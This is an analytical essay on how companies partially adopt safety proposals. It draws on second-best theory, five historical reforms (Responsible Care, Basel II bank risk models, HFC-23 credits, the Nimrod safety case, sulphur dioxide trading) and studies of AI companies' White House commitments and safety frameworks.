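If an implementer won't carry out a whole proposal, asking for as much of it as possible can be a mistake. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956 for an economy that must meet several conditions to reach the best outcome. According to their theory of the second best, if the economy can't meet one of those conditions, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even where it is still possible.

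*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) summarises their tariff example. Suppose that a small country produces coffee and imports sugar and wine, with the same tariff on both imports. The tariffs make people buy too much coffee and too little sugar and wine. The best policy would remove both tariffs, but the wine tariff has to stay. If people use sugar mainly in coffee, carrying out half of the best policy by removing the sugar tariff would lead them to drink even more coffee, which they already drink too much of. The best sugar tariff is then higher than the wine tariff.

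A safety proposal can have the same structure. For example, it might ask companies to test their models rigorously and reward them with a public safety certificate. A company might keep the certificate but run only weak tests, so that customers and governments trust a model that nobody has examined properly. To use invented numbers, suppose both parts together would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20 percentage points, rigorous tests alone would cut it by 12, and the certificate without rigorous tests would raise it by 5.

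If the company adopts both parts with probability *q* and otherwise takes only the certificate, the expected cut in risk is 20*q* − 5(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 20%. If the company would certainly adopt the rigorous tests if they were proposed without the certificate, the proposer should leave the certificate out unless *q* is above 68%. So an attractive extra can make a proposal worse when the company is likely to take the extra and drop the rest.

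Lipsey and Lancaster's result depends on the parts affecting one another. Lipsey accepts that it doesn't apply to independent parts of an economy, though he knows of few real examples. There may be more examples among safety measures. A confidential line for staff to report dangers, for instance, would probably do some good whether or not the company also adopted a certificate.

Tests are less self-contained, because their value depends on what people do with the results. *The Epistemology of Second Best*, a law review essay, extends the theory of second best to knowledge and argues that more information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, even when it costs nothing.

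When one part of a proposal falls short, the best response may be to do more of another. The political theorist David Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, works through a model in which a society's value is its freedom multiplied by its equality and its security, each measured from 0 to 1. The society can't have all three in full, and the best it can do is about 0.67 for freedom and 0.76 for each of the others. If something holds equality down to 0.6, the best response is to raise security to 0.96 and leave freedom alone. That makes up the whole loss, whereas leaving security at 0.76 would lose about a fifth of the value. The recovery is complete only because Wiens's equations make equality and security interchangeable, but the reasoning also applies to safeguards that do similar jobs. If a company will only partly secure its models against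 theft, a proposer might ask for stricter limits on which models it builds.

The theory of the second best removes the presumption that half a good proposal must be better than nothing. It doesn't show that half-measures usually do harm, or that the full proposal is a bad target. In his earlier *Assessing Ideal Theories*, Wiens argues that the theory doesn't refute the claim that ideals can be suitable targets for reform, though it does affect how philosophers should specify those targets. Lipsey advises assessing each partial improvement in its own setting, using theory, evidence and a good deal of judgement.

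### Objections to judging by likely use

If proposers offer weaker measures to reluctant companies, a company can lower the standard by being unwilling to meet it, which gives it a reason to be reluctant. Estlund's answer deals with the moral part of this worry, since Bill's duty stays the same however selfish he is. It doesn't deal with bargaining, where a company may pretend to be less willing than it is. A small pretence may be enough. In the previous section's worked example, moving 2.5 percentage points of probability between types of company changed which measure came out ahead.

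A proposer can reduce this problem by relying on what companies have done to their own disadvantage and giving little weight to what they say they would accept. The proposer can also keep stating the full standard, so that a company that has met only a weaker one isn't credited with meeting it. Companies will still have some incentive to hold out, as in any negotiation.

A prediction of failure can also bring the failure about. Suppose that several companies trust the same forecaster, and each would pause if it thought there was at least a 60% chance that the others would too. If the forecaster puts the chance at 50%, none of them pauses. If the forecaster says 70%, they all pause. Either forecast would help determine what the companies do. A proposer who drops a measure because they expect nobody to adopt it may never find out whether they were right.

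This is a good reason to consider the effects of making a forecast. It doesn't justify forecasting whatever would be most useful, because companies that found out would stop believing the forecaster. Estlund accepts that treating people as if they will behave better can sometimes improve them, but he says the decision to do so should still rest on the real probabilities. In the example, an honest proposer could say that the companies would probably pause together if each had some assurance that the others would too, and then work on providing that assurance. Pessimism about a company does much less damage when its refusal doesn't depend on what it expects others to do.

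The remaining objection is that a demanding proposal may change what implementers are willing to do. People who hear a strict measure defended for years may come to accept it, and even a measure that fails can make the next one look moderate. An estimate that treats willingness as fixed will miss these effects. Judging a proposal by its likely use should include them, because any change in companies' willingness is part of what would happen if someone argued for the proposal.

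The encyclopedia describes a case in which Apathetic Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He could give his spare money to charity tomorrow either way, but he will do so only if he reads Singer. Possibilists have to say that playing games is permissible, since he could still give tomorrow. Actualists say that he should read, because reading will change what he does. So considering how someone is likely to behave can favour an action that improves their behaviour.

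The effect still needs evidence, and a severe proposal could have the opposite effect if it united an industry against all regulation. Anthropic credits its first safety framework with better filters, which gives the objection some support. But that is one company describing the success of its own voluntary policy, so it is weak evidence of how companies respond to outside demands.

### A standard and a thing to advocate now

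These arguments leave two separate judgements to make about any proposal. A proposal is good as a standard if carrying it out would make AI acceptably safe, if implementers are able to do so, and if it doesn't demand an unreasonable sacrifice. Evidence that they won't carry it out doesn't count against it as a standard. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, limits his defence of high standards in this way and says that it doesn't extend to practical proposals.

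A proposal is worth advocating now if arguing for it would lead to better results than arguing for something else. That depends on who would adopt it, which parts they would drop and how the argument would affect them. The philosopher Travis Timmerman makes a similar distinction for individuals, between a moral "ought" and a practical "ought" that accounts for a person's failings. In the practical sense, it may be that a person ought to do something wrong now to avoid doing something worse later.

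The two judgements can conflict and both be right. In the invented example, rigorous tests with a certificate are the better standard, but it is better to advocate the tests alone to a company that would probably keep only the certificate. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic's argument for targets that companies can achieve concerns what they should commit to now, and it leaves open whether achieving those targets would be enough. If proposers published only achievable targets, a company could meet them all and still be dangerous, and nobody would have written down what more it needed to do.

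## Earlier reforms and what their implementers made of them

AI companies have had safety frameworks only since 2023, so there has been little time to learn what implementers do with such proposals. Chemical companies, banks, refrigerant factories, an air force and power companies have carried out reforms meant to make them safer or cleaner, and researchers or investigators later checked the results. Four of the five reforms failed badly, at least at first, and the fifth largely succeeded.

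### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little about this alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The association wanted to improve the public's opinion of its members by improving their environmental and safety performance.

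Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices. Companies had to have certain procedures and specialist staff, but they chose their own pollution targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but in principle it could do so by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association offered help to companies making slow progress, which one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

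In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested two opposite predictions about an industry self-regulation programme. The first was that members might improve faster than other companies because they could embarrass laggards and teach one another. The second was that poor performers might join for the good reputation and then do little, because there were no penalties.

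US factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but these owned about a third of the facilities.

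Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members. After 1990 members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year when King and Lenox compared companies and 0.021 when they compared plants. They found no significant difference in a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left. They were therefore fairly confident that the programme hadn't made members improve faster than non-members, and less confident that it had slowed them down.

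The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, so the association's members could truthfully have reported great progress. Lenox attributed the cut mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Before 1990, members and non-members had improved at about the same rate. Afterwards, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members.

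King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the comparison understates the programme's effect, some of which would appear among non-members. Members may also have reported their releases more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Later research is mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, corrected for companies choosing whether to join, and also reported unfavourable results on pollution. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants, found that membership improved companies' accident records. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

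According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that a federal report gave his research with Lenox some of the credit for improving the programme.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Certification would have been an obvious remedy for a programme in which companies assessed their own work. But bank regulators already had something similar, and banks still found ways to understate their risks.

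A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. The older international rules, Basel I, sorted loans into a few broad categories and set a fixed capital requirement for each. A safe loan required as much capital as a risky one in the same category, which encouraged banks to choose the risky one. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was supposed to tie the requirement to the actual risk by letting banks estimate that risk with their own models. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and they delayed approval until they felt comfortable with it. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters to check.

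The most important estimate was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The lower the bank's estimate, the less capital it needed.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the central bank's records of individual loans to study what German banks did with this freedom. Banks had moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, so a firm might have loans from two banks, one in a portfolio where the bank's estimate determined its capital requirement and the other in a portfolio still waiting for approval, where it did not. Both banks were estimating the same firm's chance of defaulting in the coming year.

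The banks' estimates of default rates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements, which reduced the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5%. Losses on these loans were no lower, and the banks charged at least as much interest on them, which suggests that they knew how risky the borrowers were. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the banks' estimates.

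If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The rule as they applied it therefore required only about 57% of the capital that accurate estimates would have required. That percentage is a rare measured counterpart to *d*, the share delivered, in the formula for a proposal's expected effect, although it measures capital rather than the safety that capital provides.

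The underestimates were larger at banks that were short of capital. They were also larger for apparently safe borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. Honest mistakes would probably not match the banks' interests so closely.

Still, the low estimates could have arisen without anyone changing them by hand. When a bank moved existing loans to the new system, its estimates for them didn't fall significantly. The larger errors were in loans that banks made in the year after the reform. By 2010, the estimates for these loans were about one percentage point further below actual default rates than those for loans made in the year before the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For instance, loan officers might stop recording doubts about a borrower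 that no supervisor could verify.

The large banks that used their own models increased lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the old method. Some of that lending was probably useful, and Behn and colleagues don't weigh it against the lost safety. The old rules had faults too, so the study doesn't show that regulators should have kept them.

An AI company that tests its own models for dangerous abilities has much the same incentive as these banks, because a worse result obliges it to pay for stronger safeguards.

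### Credits for destroying a waste gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which traps more than 10,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let industrialised countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for cuts in developing countries. Its designers wanted countries to make cuts where they were cheapest, and destroying HFC-23 was extremely cheap.

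Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* reports that destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, cost about 22 cents per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent and could earn as much as $16 in credits. The CDM counted a ton of HFC-23 as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide, so destroying one ton of the gas cost about $2,600 and could earn up to about $187,000. At those prices, a factory could profit by producing extra waste gas and destroying it. Nineteen HFC-23 projects accounted for half of all the credits in the scheme.

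The CDM had some protection against this. A factory could claim credits only for the waste from a limited amount of refrigerant production, and project owners had to establish a realistic baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the credits. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) examined the factories' output to see whether these safeguards had worked, and found that some plants made more waste gas when it could earn credits.

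The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that several plants produced the maximum amount of refrigerant eligible for credits each year, although their output had been lower or more variable before the credits. Demand for refrigerant is unlikely to have matched that limit year after year by chance. Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found Schneider's evidence compelling and concluded that the safeguards had failed.

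The World Bank defended the method, but it had invested in these credits, and EIA was campaigning for a change, so Schneider's study is better evidence than either side's statements. The harm to the climate is uncertain, though, because the rules were strict in other ways and factories destroyed some HFC-23 without earning credits for it. That uncredited destruction may have roughly cancelled out the excess credits, in which case the scheme had little effect on total emissions.

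A factory that raised its production to the limit broke no rule. Inspectors could confirm that it had destroyed the gas, but they could not observe how much gas it would have made without payments for destroying it. Schneider proposed a stricter benchmark for that amount, which would have reduced the reward for producing extra waste.

Safety commitments that compare a model with what is already available, such as OpenAI's consideration of "marginal risk", also depend on a baseline that nobody can observe directly, so whoever estimates the baseline has a good deal of influence over the result of the comparison.

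### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts the two-year inquiry he led for the British government. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. Poor design and later modifications had created this danger decades earlier.

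The Ministry of Defence had already adopted a reform that should have caught it. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, so that engineers would find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before an accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a ministry team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

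The government published that report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its summary. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included H73, the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how much work remained unfinished.

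The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge and didn't read the company's reports carefully. It later classified H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The ministry was also going through a long reorganisation that aimed to cut costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 people got ahead by keeping their budgets under control. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

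Many of these faults were common in military safety cases. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes consultants who, often to justify their invoices, wrote very long documents about aircraft they might never have seen. Auditors tended to check the procedure rather than the argument. The earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases.

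Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss doesn't depend only on hindsight, because BAE Systems had identified the hazard before the crash and three organisations then had the chance to ask what anyone had done about it. Still, an inquiry into a single crash has no comparison group, and BAE Systems responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

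Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he recommended that the ministry keep them but write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The British military's later safety case manual, the MAA's *MASSC*, uses the Nimrod to teach common pitfalls. What happened to the Nimrod is an example of the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues fear in AI safety cases.

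### Sulphur dioxide trading

American power companies had a record of complying with pollution rules in unhelpful ways. In the 1970s the US government limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in local air. The companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high, which spread the gas so widely that local air met the standard, but the sulphur fell as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

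In 1990 Congress limited the total sulphur dioxide that power plants could release, wherever it went, to cut yearly US emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) review the program in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*. The first phase began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units. From 2000 a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year applied to about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuel plants in the continental United States.

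The government gave each plant a number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant that emitted more than its allowances permitted had to buy more or cut its emissions. Plants could sell allowances they didn't need or save them for later, so companies had a reason to cut emissions below their limits when this was cheap. Plants had to monitor their emissions continuously, and the law set a fine of $2,000 for every ton emitted without an allowance.

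The power companies hadn't sought this reform, and Congress made concessions to pass it. Giving the allowances away avoided a fight with the companies and their customers, who would have opposed an auction. The law also encouraged plants to fit equipment that removes sulphur from chimney gas, partly to protect mines that produced high-sulphur coal. This may have raised the programme's cost, but the cap stayed the same. Zeckhauser had found similar concessions in the environmental laws of the 1970s.

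Between 1990 and 2004, power plants' yearly emissions fell by 36%, from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, while coal-fired generation rose by 25%. Emissions reached the long-term goal of 8.95 million tons in 2007. Compliance was almost 100%. The programme cost an estimated 15% to 90% less than more traditional regulation would have.

Breaking the rule cost more than following it. Schmalensee and Stavins report that following it cost an estimated $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year. Spread over the 5.7 million tons by which yearly emissions fell between 1990 and 2004, that is very roughly $90 to $350 a ton, well below the $2,000 fine. By contrast, producing more HFC-23 could be profitable.

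Some of the fall in emissions would probably have happened without the programme. Before it began, railways had become free to set their own freight rates, which the Interstate Commerce Commission had previously controlled, and it was becoming much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to eastern power plants. Comparing emissions before and after the reform therefore overstates its effect.

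The main benefit also differed from the one the reformers had in mind. More than 95% of the estimated benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which turned out to be much more harmful than anyone had known in 1990. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had expected. Estimates put the total benefit at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, far above the cost.

The market had virtually collapsed by 2012 after court decisions and new regulations, so even a programme that companies obeyed almost perfectly depended on continued government support.

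### Measurement, payment and penalties

| Reform | Who measured | Who paid for the measurement | What followed a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Member companies, assessing themselves | The companies | Offers of help, but no expulsions in the first decade |
| Bank capital rules | Banks, using models that supervisors had approved | The banks | Usually nothing, because supervisors could rarely detect a low estimate |
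| HFC-23 credits | Factories, with accredited auditors checking the results | The factories' owners or their project partners | Nothing, because making extra gas broke no rule |
| Nimrod safety case | BAE Systems and the ministry's team, with QinetiQ as adviser | The ministry | Approval, despite the open hazards |
| Sulphur dioxide trading | Continuous monitors at the power plants | The power companies | A fine of $2,000 a ton |

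Who paid the measurers doesn't by itself explain these results, because the power companies paid for their own monitors and the ministry paid other organisations to assess the Nimrod. Being paid by the people they measure can matter a great deal when measurers have to use judgement, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, found. A sensor in a chimney leaves much less room for judgement than a safety case or a model of credit risk.

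Some of these reforms had problems even though outsiders were involved. Supervisors approved the banks' models but couldn't follow everything in them. Auditors checked the HFC-23 projects and could confirm that a factory had destroyed its gas, but not that the gas would have existed without the credits. QinetiQ was there to give independent advice and could have read the reports, but didn't. King and Lenox recommended penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and these cases suggest that informed outsiders are harder to find than independent ones.

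The sulphur programme had a simple target, and its monitors directly measured the tons of sulphur dioxide that the government wanted power plants to cut. Under Responsible Care, companies reported on procedures that might or might not reduce pollution. At the Ministry of Defence, finishing a document became the goal in place of making the aircraft safe. Companies could still have evaded a limit on tons by tampering with the monitors, but that would have been fraud, and much riskier than choosing a modest target or an optimistic model.

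The fine mattered for a similar reason. A company owed $2,000 for each ton, so nobody had to decide whether it had made a reasonable effort, or whether to embarrass an important member of a trade association. Bank supervisors also had strong powers on paper, but to use them they would first have had to show that a low estimate was wrong.

Industries can sometimes regulate themselves when a government regulator can step in. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. It also had easier conditions than Responsible Care, since it covered fewer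 companies and they competed less. There are few frontier AI companies too, but they compete fiercely.

### Limits of the comparison

These five cases can't show how often reforms fail, or how likely the next one is to fail, even though four of them did. Researchers and journalists are drawn to reforms that go wrong, and nobody holds a two-year inquiry into a safety case that prevented a fire. Sulphur trading is included because it is a famous success.

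The evidence also differs in strength. The bank study comes closest to an experiment, because it compares estimates for the same firm in the same year. The findings on Responsible Care depend on how well King and Lenox allowed for differences between plants. The Nimrod inquiry explains one failure in detail but can't establish how many other safety cases were as bad, although Haddon-Cave thought the faults were widespread.

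All these industries could learn from experience, but AI companies may not be able to for the worst risks. If a bank underestimates the yearly default rate on 10,000 loans by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, it will see 50 to 100 more defaults a year than it predicted, and anyone with the records can count them. An AI company that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1% would most likely see no catastrophe in ten years. The chance of seeing none would be about 90%, compared with 99% if its estimate were right.

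Less serious incidents can supply some of the missing evidence if people act on them. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and crews and engineers came to accept the leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

Sulphur trading is also difficult to copy because AI safety has no equivalent of a ton of sulphur dioxide, a quantity that a machine can record and that closely tracks the harm. An outsider with access could check some parts of a safety framework, such as whether a company tested a model before releasing it or how many people can copy its weights. But deciding whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards still takes judgement, and at present the company usually makes that decision itself.

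## Which parts of their safety commitments AI companies adopt

Before a frontier AI company has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, it chooses which safeguards to promise, how firmly to word each promise and which promises to keep. Selective adoption means that an implementer with a long list of measures will tend to adopt those that require little money or effort, that outsiders can see, or that it already had in place.

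Counting the measures a company has adopted can mislead. Suppose a proposal has ten measures and one of them supplies half of the benefit. A company that adopts only the other nine implements 90% of the measures but delivers half of the benefit.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments covered matters such as testing, security and the marking of AI-generated content. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

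Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 indicators and scored each indicator yes or no, using only documents the companies had published. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

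The table gives the average for each commitment, with the number of companies out of 16 that met its most and least popular parts.

| Commitment | Average score | Part that most companies met | Part that fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Working on shared standards (15) | Marking audio (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Describing what the model can do (16) | Publishing safety evaluations (5) |
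| Research on risks to society | 55% | Advancing AI safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Giving the government non-public information (2) |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Using outside testers (8) | Covering all the listed risks (2) |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research on them (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
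| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing scheme (7) | Setting up a new scheme (4) |
| Model weight security | 17% | Keeping the weights in a secure environment (4) | Detecting threats from insiders (1) |

Some of these averages need adjusting. Half of the companies had no models that produced audio or images, so they got full scores for marking such content. Among the eight companies with such models, the average was 84%, still the highest of any commitment. For weight security, Wang and colleagues give a headline average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Their detailed results give 23% because they include a full score for Palantir, which to their knowledge doesn't develop frontier models.

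Two team members scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so a small difference between companies means little. The vague wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement. Meta, for instance, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

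### Cost, visibility and existing practice

Protecting model weights is expensive, and customers can't see it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies are likely to abandon their current plans for stronger security because of the cost. Companies already had weak records on security before the post. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* scored published policies, Meta did well on research into AI risks but lost points on security.

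But the low score has other possible causes. Some of the 16 companies mostly use other developers' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models, so it needed to protect those from theft only until release. And a company may have good security but not describe it in detail, because the details could help a thief.

A company's silence about a safety measure is stronger evidence that it hasn't adopted the measure if companies that adopt it usually say so. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies have a programme for detecting insider threats, and a fifth of those mention it in public. A company that says nothing then has a 44% chance of having one. Suppose also that half of all companies offer rewards for reporting flaws in their AI, and 95% of those advertise the offer, since outsiders can't respond to an offer they haven't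 heard of. A company that says nothing then has only about a 5% chance of offering rewards. The eight zeros for reward schemes are therefore better evidence of inaction than the eleven for weight security.

The need for secrecy doesn't justify complete silence about weight security. At least one developer met each of the three indicators for it, so companies can evidently disclose something. Anthropic mentioned a programme for insider threats, and OpenAI described a system that controls which staff can reach sensitive material.

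The study counted only public evidence, so visible measures would have scored higher even if companies had carried out hidden ones just as often. That means it isn't a fair test of whether companies prefer visible measures. The commitment on public reporting avoids this problem because companies promised to publish both descriptions of what their models could do and safety evaluations. All 16 published the descriptions, which help to sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations.

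Information-sharing commitments show a similar split. Every company got credit for joining a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Joining takes little effort and is good publicity. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the institute access to their models for risk assessment.

Companies probably did well on AI-generated content largely because they were already doing much of what they promised. Six of the eight companies with audio or image models sat on the steering committee of an industry coalition that had been working since 2021 on labelling where content comes from. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The study has no measurements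 from before the commitments, so it can't show how much any company changed because of them.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored 74% on average, and the other ten companies scored 41%. Membership itself earned up to two of the 30 points, which explains at most 7 percentage points of the gap. The members are also large or well-funded companies that get close public attention, so the gap doesn't show that joining an association makes a company behave better.

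No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, although doing so would cost little and attract good publicity. This doesn't fit a preference for cheap and visible measures. Strict scoring partly explains the result. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but it got no credit because its description covered what AI can do but not its limitations or effects.

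### What twelve safety frameworks promise

Companies also choose what to promise. In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the twelve published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, weighted by importance. Each criterion was scored from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median excludes six other companies that had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit but published none.

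The criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI companies could fairly object that those industries had decades to develop their methods, some of which may not suit AI. SaferAI calls the standard aspirational. A score of 18% is therefore weak evidence that a company has neglected something it could easily have done.

SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", which partly answers this objection. This is the total score a company would get if it copied the highest-scoring company's commitments on each criterion. An invented example with three companies and three equally weighted criteria shows how it works.

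| | Clear thresholds | Weight security | Outside audits | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Company B | 10% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Company C | 0% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Best on each criterion | 80% | 70% | 50% | 67% |

None of the three companies scores above 30%, but a company that copied the best of each would score 67%. This ceiling is higher because the companies have left out different things. If all three had the same scores as Company A, the ceiling would be only 30%.

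The ceiling for the real frameworks was 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. A company could therefore improve a good deal, at least on paper, without inventing anything new.

The figure is probably too high, though. Scoring involves judgement, so taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion will tend to select some that are too generous. Some of the top scores also went to G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, whose framework SaferAI helped to write. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from outside the five companies that SaferAI treats as leading in model capability. A company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model soon can promise strict precautions without giving up much.

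### Commitments that limit management

SaferAI grouped its criteria under four headings. Risk identification means finding out what could go wrong, and risk analysis means deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks the results.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
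|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Even the best frameworks did poorly on risk analysis, which suggests that nobody in the industry has a good method yet. No company, for example, stated how likely a given degree of harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. For most governance commitments, however, at least one company has already written a strong version. G42 has a committee of senior managers for AI risk and promises yearly external audits. OpenAI has a standing group that advises its leaders on safety, and its board can reverse the leaders' decisions. Anthropic has an executive responsible for carrying out its policy. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing about internal audits of AI risk.

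A committee or an internal auditor costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so expense is a weak explanation for the gap. Inexperience might explain it at a young company, but is less convincing for Microsoft and Amazon, which scored only 25% and 21% on governance despite having long had ordinary corporate controls.

Companies may be more reluctant to give up control than to spend money. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model, which a company can do while leaving the final decision to its chief executive. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, which would cost almost nothing but could embarrass the company at a bad moment. The scores don't measure motives, and some companies may not have thought of making this promise. Still, a proposer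 who estimates only the money and staff time a measure needs will probably be too optimistic that companies will adopt measures that let someone else overrule or contradict management.

### Promises that a company cannot break

A company can also include a measure in its framework but word it so loosely that it requires nothing. If a framework says that the company "may consider" a pause, the company can comply without considering one. SaferAI scored such wording lower than firm commitments. Most frameworks used it for their commitments to pause.

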